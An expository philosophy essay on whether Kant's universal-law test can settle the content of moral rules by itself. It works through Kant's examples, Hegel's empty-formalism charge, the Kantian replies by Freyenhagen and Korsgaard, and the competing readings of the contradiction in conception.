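# Can universalisability alone fix the content of moral rules? Shafer-Landau's objections and the Kantian replies

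## How does Kant's universal-law test work?

A principle of action is universalisable if a person could will it, without contradiction, as a law that everyone follows. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) put this idea at the centre of his ethics. He held that a single principle of reason underlies every moral duty, and that anyone can use it to test a proposed action by asking whether they could will the principle behind the action as a law for everybody. If they could not, the action is wrong. Critics since Kant's own day, among them G. W. F. Hegel and more recently the American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, have objected that this test cannot by itself distinguish right principles from wrong ones. On their view, anyone who gets a definite answer from it has also relied on something else.

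### The false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who badly needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend him anything unless he firmly promises to repay it by a fixed date. He wants to make the promise, but he has enough conscience left to ask whether it would be right.

Kant separates the question of whether a lying promise is prudent from the question of whether it is right. A reputation for lying might harm the man more than the loan would help him, and he has good reason to consider that. But prudence gives him only what Kant calls a hypothetical imperative, a command to do something as a means to an end one already wills, such as "make no lying promises, if you want to keep your credit." The command no longer binds someone who gives up that end. Kant remarks that the physician's rules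 for curing a patient and the poisoner's rules for killing one are on a par in this respect, since each set serves its purpose perfectly well. A categorical imperative commands an action without reference to any further end, so it binds every rational agent whatever he wants.

Kant thinks moral requirements must be categorical, and he argues that there is ultimately only one categorical imperative. He first states it as the Formula of Universal Law (4:421 in the standard pagination of his works): act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. The test is the procedure for applying this formula to a particular maxim.

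A maxim is the principle a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives it the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is an act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. Following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, the entry sets out the test in four steps (Shafer-Landau teaches a version with three).

The man first states his maxim, which Kant words for him: when I believe I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although I know I never will. He then recasts the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who believes himself short of money always makes such a promise. Third, he tries to conceive of acting on the maxim in that world, but he cannot. Everyone there, including lenders, knows that needy borrowers will not repay, so nobody believes their promises and people laugh at them as empty pretence.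 Yet the man's plan depends on being believed. He has to imagine a world in which the practice of promising works well enough for him to exploit it and in which, because everyone shares his policy, there is no such practice.

The man's maxim contains no contradiction by itself, and people do make lying promises. The contradiction appears only when he combines his maxim with its universal version. A maxim has a contradiction in conception if it cannot coherently be thought of, or cannot work, as a law for everyone. Kant writes that the universal law would make both the promise and its purpose impossible, and his readers still disagree about which of these impossibilities is the contradiction he meant.

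If the maxim had got past this point, the man's fourth step would have been to ask whether he could rationally will to act on it in such a world. He may act on it only if the answer is yes.

### The refusal to help

The fourth step matters in another of Kant's examples. A man whose life is going well sees others struggling with hardships he could easily relieve. He will take nothing from them and does not envy them, but he does not care to contribute anything to their welfare.

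Kant grants that the maxim of not helping others in need could be a law of nature, and that the human race would survive under it. He even thinks people would get on better than they do in a world where they talk about benevolence, practise it occasionally, and cheat each other when they can. But he denies that anyone could will such a law. A person who willed it might later need help from others, and would have deprived himself of all hope of getting it.

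The argument is compressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains a similar example, the neglect of one's talents, using two further claims of Kant's that also apply here. Kant holds that whoever rationally wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it, and that every human being wills his own happiness by what he calls natural necessity. Since no human being can be sure of managing without others, the man already wills that help be available if he needs it. If he willed a law of universal indifference, he would also will that help not be available. This is a contradiction in the will: the maxim could be a law for everyone, but a rational agent could not will it as one.

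Kant ties the two kinds of failure to two kinds of duty. A contradiction in conception gives rise to a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions to suit one's inclinations, so the borrower must never act on his maxim. A contradiction in the will gives rise to an imperfect duty, which leaves some latitude. The prosperous man must help others sometimes and to some extent, but he can largely decide how often and whom to help. Kant's two other examples concern duties to oneself and divide the same way. He holds that the maxim of killing oneself from self-love, when life threatens more ill than pleasure, cannot be a law of nature at all. The maxim of neglecting one's talents could be such a law, but he holds that no rational being could will it to be one.

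### Three claims under one name

Philosophers use the word "universalisability" for at least three claims, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest version of universalisability is that like cases require like judgments. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, defended it as a thesis about the logic of moral language. Anyone who calls one act wrong must, to be consistent, say the same of any other act that is like it in the relevant respects. The mere fact that different people performed the two acts is not a relevant difference. Hare was explicit that no substantive moral conclusion follows from this.

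Hare's own main example supports his point. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B would like to imprison A. But if B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, and most people in B's position would rather drop the judgment. This argument relies on more than consistency. *Hare on Universalizability*, by LeMasters, shows that Hare counted several ingredients in it, including B's wish to stay out of prison. B might lack that wish, or override it because he believes so firmly in prison for people who do not pay that he is ready to go there himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic and conceded, at this stage of his work, that the argument did not work against him. B's code is harsh, but he judges like cases alike because he applies it to everyone including himself, and the same is true of the adherents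 of any moral code who apply it without exempting particular individuals.

A principle can also be universal in this sense and very detailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with distinguishing "universal" from "general". A rule about giving true evidence on oath covers far fewer cases than a rule about telling the truth, but both are fully universal because neither mentions any individual. Hare later tried to answer the problem of the fanatic by arguing that prescribing for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's preferences, which led him to a form of utilitarianism. The premise of this argument is much stronger than the thesis that like cases call for like judgments.

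The question "What if everyone did that?" is about results. Marcus Singer built a theory on it in his book *Generalization in Ethics*. *The Generalization Argument Defended* restates his reasoning that if the results of everyone's doing something would be disastrous, then no one ought to do it. He connects the two with the principle that if not everyone ought to do a thing, no one ought to do it without adequate justification. This argument relies on a premise about value, since someone has to judge which results would be disastrous.

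Many people take this to be Kant's question too, and John Stuart Mill thought it was all Kant really had. O'Neill's *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) quotes Mill's complaint that Kant never finds any contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose to incur the consequences. Kant may slip into this at times, but it is not what he claims to be doing. He writes that a maxim which fails is objectionable "not for the sake of any disadvantage impending for you or someone else", and the case of the man who will not help supports him. Kant concedes that a world of indifferent people might go better than ours, which would count in favour of the man's maxim if Kant were adding up results, but he still rejects it.

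Kant requires that one *can* will the maxim as a law for all, and O'Neill stresses the "can". The requirement does not appeal to what people want, what would make them happy or what they would agree to, and Kant dismissed the golden rule as trivial. Simplified versions of the test often miss this. In the teaching slides *Kant's Categorical Imperative*, for instance, the second half of the test is whether the agent would be *willing* to have everyone act on the maxim. The slides then point out that a person who does not care whether anyone recycles could throw his bottles in the bin with a clear conscience. If the question is instead what a rational agent could will, his not caring does not settle it.

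The borrower's case shows that Kant's requirement goes beyond Hare's thesis. The borrower could consistently say, and mean it, that anyone who needs money may make a false promise, even to him. He would be judging like cases alike, but he would still fail Kant's test because his maxim cannot work as a law for everyone.

### What "formal" means, and what goes into the test

Kant says the categorical imperative concerns the form of an action's principle, not the action's matter or result. His model is logic, which he calls formal because it deals with the rules of thinking "without distinction among objects". The pattern "All A are B; this is an A; so this is a B" is valid whatever A and B stand for. The Formula of Universal Law likewise mentions no particular act, end or good. "Do not lie" and "make people happy" are not formal in this sense, because the first names an act and the second an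 end.

A formal principle needs material to work on, and in Kant's test the maxim supplies it. This is not suspicious in itself, since a pattern of inference also needs premises. But logic alone cannot determine which premises are true, whereas Kant thinks his formal principle does determine which maxims people may act on. His critics dispute whether the form of the principle determines this or whether the answer was already contained in the maxim.

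The borrower's reasoning relied on the fact that people stop believing promises that are often broken. If lenders had no memory and never gossiped, they might go on believing false promises indefinitely, even if everyone made them. Non-moral information of this sort is a *factual input*. Kant says that a person inexperienced in the ways of the world can run the test, but he also says that applying moral laws takes a power of judgment "sharpened through experience". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on his ethics notes that many of the specific duties he later defends seem to rest on general facts about human beings, though on another interpretation Kant is using idealised models that he assumes in advance of experience.

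The test also requires a *description*, a choice of which features of the act, its purpose and its circumstances to include in the maxim. Kant supplies this description for the borrower. Suppose the man had instead described himself as borrowing money and promising to repay it, leaving out that he knows he cannot. This maxim would pass, because nothing goes wrong if everyone in need does that. The same act would then get the opposite verdict, so we need a reason to include his knowledge that he cannot repay in the maxim.

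Finally, suppose we ask the man why the collapse of promising should count against him, and he answers that lenders have a right to their money, or that a society without trust is a bad one. He may well be correct, but he has used a *moral input*, a premise about what is right, good or owed that he brought to the test rather than derived from it. Kant's own account of the case contains no such premise on its face. Other cases are harder to classify. When Kant says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, he offers this as a truth about rational willing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry finds the claim unconvincing, and a sceptic could instead read it as an ideal of how to live.

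Some inputs are more awkward for Kant than others. He can accept factual input with little difficulty, because nobody can apply a principle to the world without knowing something about the world. The choice of description is more troublesome if two honest descriptions of one act can lead to different verdicts. Accepting a moral input would be the most serious concession. If the test rules out false promising only for someone who already believes that lenders have a right to repayment, then the verdict depends on that belief, and universalisability alone has not fixed the content of the rule.

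## Why did Kant think form was enough, and why did Hegel call the test empty?

Kant thought he could derive the Formula of Universal Law from the bare idea of a moral law, without any premise about what is good or owed. His case for it therefore did not rest on its giving sensible answers about borrowing and helping. If the derivation works, the formula itself contains no moral assumptions, even if people bring some to the test when they apply it. If the derivation fails, Kant needs another reason to think this is the right test.

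Kausar (2019) explains in *Hegel's Empty Formalism Critique* why Kant wanted a principle of this kind. Earlier moralists had based duty on sympathy, self-love or other facts about human beings. Kant thought this made duty unreliable, since a person who keeps his word because it benefits him may stop when it no longer does. He also thought people have a strong tendency to argue themselves out of duties that conflict with their wishes, which would be harder to do if the moral law did not depend on anyone's wishes.

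### From an unconditional law to the formula

Kant gives the derivation twice in the *Groundwork*. At 4:402 he starts from the person who acts from duty, and at 4:420–421 he starts from the concept of a categorical imperative. The reasoning is much the same in both places:

1. A moral requirement binds every rational agent, whatever he happens to want.
2. A principle that tells people to act for the sake of some object, such as wealth or a good reputation, binds only those who want the object.
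3. The moral law therefore cannot get its authority from any object of desire, and we have to leave all such objects out of it.
4. Once we have left them out, nothing remains of the law but its form, which is that it holds universally.
5. So the law can command only that our maxims conform to universal law as such.
6. That is, we ought to act only on maxims that we can also will to become universal laws.

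Kant says he cannot tell what a hypothetical imperative will command until he knows the end it serves, but he knows at once what a categorical imperative contains, because his argument has ruled out everything except the form of a law.

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, objects in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law* (2006) that a principle can bind people regardless of their desires and still have substantive content. For example, the principle that everyone ought to relieve suffering when they can do so without much sacrifice names an end, so it is not formal in Kant's sense. But it is meant to apply to callous people as well as kind ones, and if it is true, a callous person cannot escape it by saying that he does not care. Parfit argues that Kant's definition of a categorical imperative leads him to overlook ends that reason might require everyone to have.

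A Kantian may ask how an end could have authority over someone who does not want it, unless a prior law required him to adopt it. Kant held that an object can determine the will only through the pleasure a person expects from it. If that is right, every principle that starts from an object depends on desire, and lines 3 and 4 stand. But Kant's claim about motivation and reasons is contestable, and it does not follow from the idea of an unconditional law. Parfit thought that a revised version of the formula could support contractualism, the view that right principles are those that everyone could rationally accept, but he objected that Kant had not shown the formula to be the only candidate.

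Other critics accept the argument as far as line 5 and object to what comes next. *About the Groundwork*, a commentary, objects to the words "that is" at 4:402, which suggest that the last two lines are equivalent. They do not look equivalent, because a person can conform to universal law as such just by obeying whatever universal laws there are. A utilitarian believes that one law, to maximise happiness, holds for every rational agent, so by her own lights she conforms to universal law when she maximises happiness. She does not need to ask whether she could will her maxim as a law for everyone.

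The American philosopher Bruce Aune made this criticism, and Stephen Engstrom later repeated it. According to *On a Presumed Omission in Kant's Derivation of the Categorical Imperative* (2011), which replies to them, they hold that Kant's grounds support only the weaker requirement that a maxim conform to a universal law, so he has left out at least one substantive premise. This bears on the charge of emptiness because line 5, which does seem to follow from the idea of an unconditional law, gives no guidance on what to do. Line 6 gives some, but Aune thinks Kant has not justified it.

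Henry Allison agreed with Aune that the argument of the *Groundwork* has a gap, but in *On a Presumed Gap in the Derivation of the Categorical Imperative* (1991) he holds that Kant can close it by bringing in freedom. Kant accepted the reciprocity thesis, which *Reciprocity Thesis in Kant and Hegel* states as the claim that to be free is to be subject to the demands of morality, and vice versa. On Kant's account, a free agent acts on a desire only if he makes it his maxim to do so. We can therefore ask why he adopted that maxim, and his desire alone cannot fully justify it, because he was free not to act on it. A complete justification has to hold for any rational agent, whatever he wants.

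This reply works well against an egoist who proposes as a universal law that everyone ought to pursue their own happiness. His law rests on a desire for happiness, and a free agent can ask why he should act on that desire. It is harder to see how the reply excludes the principle about relieving suffering, which is meant to bind even people who have no wish to relieve it. The reply also makes the formula depend on a strong conception of freedom, which someone could reject while still believing that morality binds everyone.

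Gaut and Kerstein (1999), in *The Derivation without the Gap*, reject the view of Aune and Allison, which they describe as the received one. On their reconstruction, the argument gives grounds for ruling out rival candidates for the supreme principle, including a utilitarian one. Greimann (2024), in *Illocutionary Logic as a Tool for Reconstructing Kant's Derivation of the Formula*, has tried to derive the formula from the conditions under which a categorical imperative succeeds as a command. Scholars keep having to reconstruct the argument, which suggests that Kant's own wording leaves something out.

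### Everyone at once, or anyone at all

Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, thinks Kant changed the meaning of "universal" partway through. A law with no limiting conditions requires what is now called supervenience: if my circumstances and purpose justify my act, they justify the same act by any possible agent who shares them. This is close to Hare's thesis that like cases call for like judgments. But at 4:421 Kant instead asks whether I could will my maxim in a world where everybody follows it because I do.

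Forschler puts the difference in symbols, where *Mx* means that agent *x* follows the maxim and *W* means "I will that". The requirement of supervenience is (*x*)*WMx*, where *x* ranges over all possible agents in all possible worlds. The Formula of Universal Law is *W*(*x*)*Mx*, where I will that all the agents of a single world follow the maxim together. The formula thus adds the circumstance that everyone else is following the maxim too, and a maxim may be harmless in that circumstance but disastrous outside it. Forschler calls the result heteronomous, Kant's word for a will that takes its law from something other than its own reason, because the agent has to guide himself by what would be rational for a "magical agent" whose choices could make everyone else follow him.

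He offers several maxims that wrongly pass for this reason. One is to drive on the left in order to arrive safely, which is safe if everyone does it but dangerous in France, where people drive on the right. Another is never to use violence, in order to promote peace. A third is to give exactly one's share of the help that people need, with that help divided equally among everyone who could give it.

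The driving example is the weakest, because a man who drives on the left in France to arrive safely has chosen a foolish means to his own end. A Kantian can reject his maxim as imprudent before applying the moral test. The maxim of doing only one's share of the helping is a much harder case. Suppose two strangers come upon two drowning children. One stranger walks away, and the other rescues one child and goes home, having done his share. If everyone acted on the second stranger's maxim, both children would live, and he could count on enough help whenever he needed it. Universalising his maxim therefore produces neither kind of contradiction, though Kant cannot have wanted to permit him to leave the other child to drown.

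Forschler also describes a man who rolls six dice every morning and, if all show a six, kills someone that day provided he expects to gain by it. The chance of six sixes is one in 46,656, so even if everyone followed this maxim, each person's risk of being killed would be less than one per cent a year. That would make people's purposes a little less secure, but not impossible to achieve. Forschler concludes that the test should account for how likely our ends are to be frustrated. Kant's argument about helping already depends on a risk of this sort, since the prosperous man may never need anyone's help.

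Forschler grants that a maxim which fails Kant's formula is defective, but he objects to inferring that a maxim which passes is permissible. His replacement test asks how far a maxim threatens our rational ends across all the situations in which people might follow it, and this requires an account of which ends are rational. He counts preserving one's life and developing one's talents among them, which does not follow from supervenience alone.

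### Pistorius asks for the good first

Hermann Andreas Pistorius reviewed the *Groundwork* in 1786, the year after it appeared, and objected that Kant's test, the categorical imperative, needs a prior conception of the good. *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021) points out that Pistorius raised this objection long before Hegel made the same charge in 1802.

Kant's example of the man who will not help others shows why someone might think form is not enough. To know that no rational agent could will universal indifference, we have to know something about what a rational agent wills, and it is natural to suppose that he wills what is good. If so, we need to know what is good before we can apply the test.

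Kant replied to the objection, which he attributes to a reviewer he respects, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He insisted that we must determine the concept of the good after the moral law and by means of it (5:62–63). If we began with the good instead, we would have no law by which to recognise it and could only go by whether an object pleased us. Only experience can tell us what pleases us, and a principle based on such experience would bind only those whom the object pleased. Kant thought this outcome was unavoidable for philosophers who began with the good, whether they placed it in happiness, perfection or the will of God.

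Kant's reply assumes that anything we identify as good before we have the law must rest on pleasure or desire. Parfit denies this, and Pistorius did not have to accept it either. *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* concludes that Kant merely reasserted the priority of the right over the good. It finds a fuller answer in what Kant says elsewhere about humanity as an end in itself and about the highest good as the complete object of morality, but neither idea is part of the universal-law test.

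### Deposits and property

Hegel bases his version of the charge on an example from the same *Critique* (5:27). A man's maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means. He holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant asks whether there could be a law that everyone may deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove otherwise. He answers that such a law would destroy itself, because there would be no deposits at all.

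In his essay on natural law, published in 1802–03, Hegel asks what would be contradictory about a world without deposits. People would keep their silver at home or bury it in the garden, which may be inconvenient but is not incoherent. The absence of deposits would contradict something only if we had already assumed that there ought to be deposits, or property for people to deposit. In that case, our grounds for condemning the man come from that assumption, and the test adds nothing to it.

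Nearly twenty years later, Hegel generalises the point in the remark to section 135 of *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*. He writes that the absence of property is in itself no more contradictory than the absence of this or that people, or of human life altogether. Theft and murder contradict the principle that property and human life should exist and be respected, he argues, but the test cannot establish that principle. He adds that one could use the test to justify "any wrong or immoral mode of action". So he is claiming that the test always needs a moral premise, and that a bad premise would produce a bad rule.

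The earlier essay also gives an example of a good maxim that seems to fail the test. Hegel argues that if everyone helped the poor, there would be either no poor people left or nobody left who could help them, so the maxim abolishes itself when made universal. Kausar takes a further example, the duty to defend one's country, to show that Hegel thought nobody could explain why a person is bound by a particular duty without considering its content.

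### Where the Kantians find the contradiction

Hegel looks for a contradiction within the world that the universal law would produce. Kant's defenders reply that the contradiction lies between that world and what the agent is trying to do. The man with the deposit means to profit from the practice of leaving valuables with other people. If everyone acted as he does, there would be no such practice, and he would have no deposit to keep. It does not matter whether a world without deposits would be bad, because his own plan depends on deposits.

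Freyenhagen's review of the recent debate, *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?* (2011), sets out this reply. He explains that an agent who uses an institution already accepts it in a sufficient sense, so nobody has to justify the institution to reject the agent's maxim. Christine Korsgaard has developed a version in which the universal law defeats the agent's own purpose, but Freyenhagen notes that Kantians can give the reply however they interpret the contradiction.

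The same reply applies to helping the poor. Someone who helps them wants their need to end, so he has succeeded if no one is poor. His maxim covers what to do when people are in need, and does not require that there always be such people. The borrower's maxim, by contrast, defeats his purpose when universalised. Hegel mistakenly treats the two cases as alike because he attends to what disappears and ignores what the agent wanted.

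Kausar disagrees, arguing that the test gives the right result in the deposit case only if we bring some content to it, whichever kind of contradiction we look for. She is right that the man's maxim is about a deposit, and that nobody can understand what a deposit is without some idea of property. But the content we need here is factual. We need to know that the institution exists and how people would react if everyone abused it. Hegel says we must also assume that the institution ought to exist, but the Kantian reply shows that in this case we don't need that assumption.

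This argument succeeds only in part, however, because it depends on the agent's exploiting a practice that his universalised maxim would destroy. Hegel's remark is about murder as well as theft, and a man who kills his rival relies on no such practice. Hegel also ignores contradictions in the will. Freyenhagen suggests that Hegel may have thought Kant's whole project would fail if it could not account for strict duties such as the duty not to steal. Even so, a complete case that the test is empty would have to address the argument about helping others.

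### Which form of the charge survives

Freyenhagen divides Hegel's remark into three claims: that no doctrine of duties follows from the mere idea of duty for duty's sake, that the test cannot sort proposed duties brought to it from outside, and that immoral maxims can pass it.

Many Kantians concede that no list of duties follows from the mere idea of duty. Kant says in the *Groundwork* that he is only identifying and establishing the supreme principle, and that applying it to human beings requires knowledge of what they are like. Freyenhagen observes that on this view Hegel's claim is correct but has limited force. Some Kantians go further and read Kant as a moral realist, who thinks that moral truths hold independently of our reasoning. They say he took our duties as given and offered the test only as a guard against self-deception. That defence avoids the objection but gives up the idea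 that universalisability fixes the content of moral rules.

The claim that the test cannot sort proposed duties is too strong, since the test does rule out what the borrower and the keeper of the deposit propose to do. Freyenhagen responds that it rules out exploiting or defying an institution whether or not the institution deserves to survive. His example is the segregated buses of the American South, where the law kept black passengers out of the front seats. If Rosa Parks had made it her maxim always to sit at the front when she took the bus, the test would have forbidden something admirable, because a bus has only so many front seats and not everyone could have acted on her maxim.

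This is not the best example for his purpose. The maxim fails because seats are scarce, and it would fail in the same way for a passenger on an unsegregated bus who liked the view. A better example would be a clerk who swears loyalty to a persecuting government so that he can forge exit papers for its victims. He relies on the government's trust in the oath, and if everyone in his position swore falsely, the oath would be useless to him. His maxim has the same structure as the borrower's. To say that the borrower acts wrongly and the clerk does not, we have to include the persecution in the clerk's maxim and give a reason for including it.

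Kantians say that the fault in such cases lies in how the maxim is worded. Freyenhagen tests this answer on an imaginary footballer called Eric Cantona, who kicks a fan for insulting him. His maxim is to kick whatever matter occupies a certain space when he, a French player with a certain shirt number, is insulted by this particular fan on this date in this stadium. Everyone could adopt that maxim and hardly anything would change, because it would apply at most once. Kantians answer that this is not really his maxim, because he would have kicked the fan even if he had been wrong about the date. A maxim has to be one that the agent sincerely acts on, be a sensible means to his end, and concern a type of action rather than a single occasion. These conditions come from the idea of a maxim, so they bring in no moral content.

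Freyenhagen accepts that this removes many of the strange cases, but he thinks it misses what is wrong with the kick. A man who sincerely held such a maxim, with all its details, still ought not to kick anyone. A sincere person can also leave the morally important feature out of his maxim because he does not notice it.

Barbara Herman, an influential recent Kantian, concedes something close to this. She thinks people bring to the test what she calls rules of moral salience, which they learn as they grow up and use to recognise the features of a situation that call for moral thought. She writes that agents without any such knowledge would be very unlikely to describe their actions in a morally appropriate way. Freyenhagen asks what the test then has left to do. Many of the people who hid Jews from the Nazis simply saw that others were in danger and did not consult a principle.

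A rule of salience partly answers his question, because it may mark deception as something to examine without classing this deception as wrong. The test can then settle whether it is wrong. Freyenhagen allows that the test may also help people weigh features against one another and resist the temptation to make excuses for themselves. But a rule that picks out deception and ignores the colour of the lender's coat is already a modest moral input. The surviving charge is therefore weaker than Hegel's. The test can condemn some maxims without presupposing that the institution at stake is good, but it cannot reliably separate right maxims from wrong ones unless its user already has some sense of what matters morally.

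Freyenhagen sees a further problem in this. Kant wanted a standard that anyone could use to judge the practices of his own society. If people learn what is morally salient from their society, then those who grow up in a corrupt one may never include the relevant facts in their maxims, and applying the test will not reveal the omission. Kantians reply that Hegelians are worse placed. Karl Ameriks argues that Hegel can criticise a slave-owning culture only by falling back on respect for human beings as ends in themselves, the kind of abstract principle he meant to go beyond. Freyenhagen answers that such a principle cannot serve as an independent check if people need the same moral upbringing to apply it. He concludes that the Hegelians win, but only on a "split decision".

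## What kind of contradiction does the test look for?

The Kantian reply to Hegel works only if the agent exploits a practice, and a murderer need not exploit one. Whether his maxim fails the universalisability test depends on what counts as a contradiction, and Kant's wording allows several interpretations.

In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) distinguishes three readings of the contradiction in conception. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action it proposes would be impossible in a world where everyone acted on it. On the teleological reading, it fails if its universal adoption would conflict with a natural purpose, such as the purpose of an instinct. On the practical reading, which she defends, it fails if the agent could not achieve his own purpose by acting on it in a world where everyone else did too.

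She finds support for each interpretation in Kant's texts and thinks he may not have noticed that they differ, because the borrower's maxim fails under all of them. She therefore argues mainly on philosophical grounds, and one of her requirements limits what the test can take from outside. We have to assume something about rational willing to say what contradicts a rational will, but that assumption must not have moral content. If we defined a rational agent as someone who opposes bad consequences for people in general, we would find a contradiction whenever a universal law did harm. But that definition would assume what Kant is trying to show, namely that rationality commits us to morality.

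### When a practice disappears

On the logical reading, the borrower's maxim fails because, if everyone acted on it, the kind of promise he needs to make would no longer exist. Korsgaard calls promising a conventional action because it is possible only while people generally follow the rules of a practice. If everyone abuses a practice, it stops serving its purpose and people give it up. Any maxim of exploiting a practice by breaking its rules therefore fails, including the clerk's maxim of swearing falsely to a persecuting government.

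Killing is a natural action. It depends only on the laws of nature, and people cannot make it impossible by doing it too much. Paul Dietrichson, who defended a version of the logical reading, illustrated the difficulty with a woman who resolves to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a proper maxim, because it leaves out the woman's reason. She substitutes a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world in which every parent did this would be horrible, but we can describe it without contradiction, so on the logical reading there is no contradiction in conception. She remarks that it could even happen in our world.

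Dietrichson's solution was that such a maxim produces a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard thinks this gives the wrong kind of duty. Kant ties contradictions in the will to wide duties, which leave some latitude. He also holds that nobody can enforce duties to have certain ends, because the law cannot make a person have an end. But the duty not to kill a child is strict, and other people may enforce it.

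Barbara Herman gave the best-known version of the worry about latitude. She considered the maxim of killing whenever necessary to get what I want, and argued that it fails only because every agent must will the conditions of his own continued agency, including that others not kill him. This puts killing in the same class as refusing to help. Since we may sometimes decline to help, it seems to follow that we may sometimes kill. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, replies that the argument conflates two ways of not helping. A medical student who is committed to helping people, but spends a week alone studying for her exams, helps nobody that week. She is not acting on a maxim of never helping, and she would still look after an injured hiker who came to her door. Kant gives latitude to people like her, who have adopted the maxim of helping and limit it for the sake of another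 duty, but he gives nobody latitude to act on a maxim that fails the test.

Kleingeld seems to be right about this, since the formula requires us to act *only* on maxims that pass. The point about enforcement needs a separate answer, because we still have to explain why others may use force against a killer but not against a miser. The solution also makes the logical reading less attractive. That reading was appealing because it used an uncontroversial notion of contradiction and needed only facts about how practices survive. If the case against killing rests on what every agent must will, the logical reading also needs a theory of rational willing.

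### What nature intends

Kant's own argument against suicide uses the language of natural purposes. He says that the function of self-love is to further life, and that a nature whose law was to destroy life through that same feeling would contradict itself. Korsgaard reconstructs the argument from a principle Kant states elsewhere in the *Groundwork*, that any organ we find serving a purpose is the one best adapted to it. If everyone killed themselves from self-love when life looked bad, self-love would not be well adapted to preserving life.

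This looks promising for natural actions, because an instinct can have a purpose without belonging to any practice. We could treat a child's crying in the same way, since it serves to bring a parent to feed or comfort the child. Under a law of killing the children who cry most, crying would instead get them killed.

The parent can accept all of this and keep doing what she does. Korsgaard points out that the man who intends to kill himself does not plan to use the instinct of self-preservation and may not care whether it works. He can will that both the instinct and its purpose disappear. To rule out his maxim, we would have to assume that people ought to go on living, which is Hegel's objection again. In the borrower's case, the Kantian could answer that the man himself relies on promising. Neither the suicidal man nor the parent relies on anything in this way, and the parent would be better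 off if children did not cry at all.

Korsgaard also notes that this version of the reading makes no real use of universalisation. If it is wrong to use an instinct against its purpose, it is wrong even when only one person does it. Kant argues this way in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he objects to lying because it violates the natural purpose of communication.

The Scottish philosopher H. J. Paton had a subtler version, in which the agent asks whether a will that aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could consistently will the maxim as a law of human nature. This version does not depend on what nature happens to intend. But Paton admitted that to condemn false promising, we have to assume that keeping promises, and the trust it creates, are essential to that harmony. To condemn the parent's maxim, we would have to assume that harmony requires letting noisy children live.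 It surely does, but assuming this comes very close to assuming that killing them is wrong. Korsgaard agrees with Paton that pure reason aims at a harmony of purposes, but she thinks that only morality tells us how to achieve it, so moral reasoning cannot start from it.

Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, thinks that she misunderstands how Kant uses teleology to rule out immoral maxims, and that the logical reading is more faithful to his text than the practical one. He may be right about the text, but the suicidal man could still make his reply. Anyone who derives a rule from a natural purpose has to explain why the agent must share that purpose.

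### When the agent defeats himself

The practical reading avoids this difficulty because it uses a purpose the agent already has. Korsgaard bases it on Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives, which he says are analytic. A person who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, thinks of himself as bringing it about, and so as using some means. Willing the end therefore includes willing the means, and someone who wills an end while also willing that his means not work contradicts himself. Korsgaard insists that this contradiction is no less strict than believing something and its negation. The borrower acts on the thought that a false promise is a way to get cash, but in willing his maxim as a law for everyone, he wills a world in which that thought is false.

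The same notion covers contradictions in the will, except that the thwarted purpose belongs to the will itself and need not appear in the maxim. Korsgaard suggests two such purposes, the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends and its freedom to adopt new ones. Both would suffer in a world without mutual help. She leaves open which purposes are essential and how to show that they are, so her argument about helping has a premise she has not yet defended.

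To test for a contradiction in conception, we state the agent's purpose in the maxim and ask whether his action would still achieve that purpose if everyone acted on the maxim. Korsgaard says the test identifies actions that work only because most people do not do them. Some natural actions are of this kind. In her example, a man who is second in line for a job considers murdering the front-runner. If this were the normal way of getting jobs, he would become a target as soon as he had one. He might object that his purpose was to get the job and that staying alive is a separate matter, but Korsgaard replies that he has to be alive to have the job. More generally, she borrows Mill's thought that nothing is much good to us if somebody stronger can take it away at any moment. Wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it, and universal violence would leave nobody secure.

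We can extend this argument to the parent. She wants to sleep, and people are especially vulnerable when they are asleep. If people generally killed whoever kept them awake, someone disturbed by her snoring might kill her. She would be willing a night's rest while also willing a world in which she could not count on surviving the night.

But the extension works only if we change the maxim. The maxim Korsgaard gives the parent is about killing children who cry, and the parent is no longer a child. If everyone acted on it, many infants would die and the adults would sleep soundly, so she would achieve her purpose. She might not have survived her own infancy under such a law, but she might have if she rarely cried. To show that the law would threaten her security now, we have to describe her as killing people who disturb her sleep, or people who are in her way. Both this description and the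 narrower one are fair, and the practical reading gives us no way to choose between them.

Korsgaard has a second argument about the job-seeker, which does not depend on his fear of being the next victim. If candidates regularly murdered their rivals, employers would stop getting the best people and would change how they made appointments, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret. Murder would then no longer be a way of getting a job. Violence often depends on social arrangements that would not survive its general use. But the parent who kills her child in order to sleep does not depend on any such arrangement, because the child's death is enough to make the house quiet.

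Kleingeld doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose, and killing from hatred supports her doubt. Suppose a man kills someone he hates, wanting only that person's death and not some good that he will later need to protect. He achieves his purpose when the victim dies, and he would achieve it just as fully in a world where everyone killed the people they hated.

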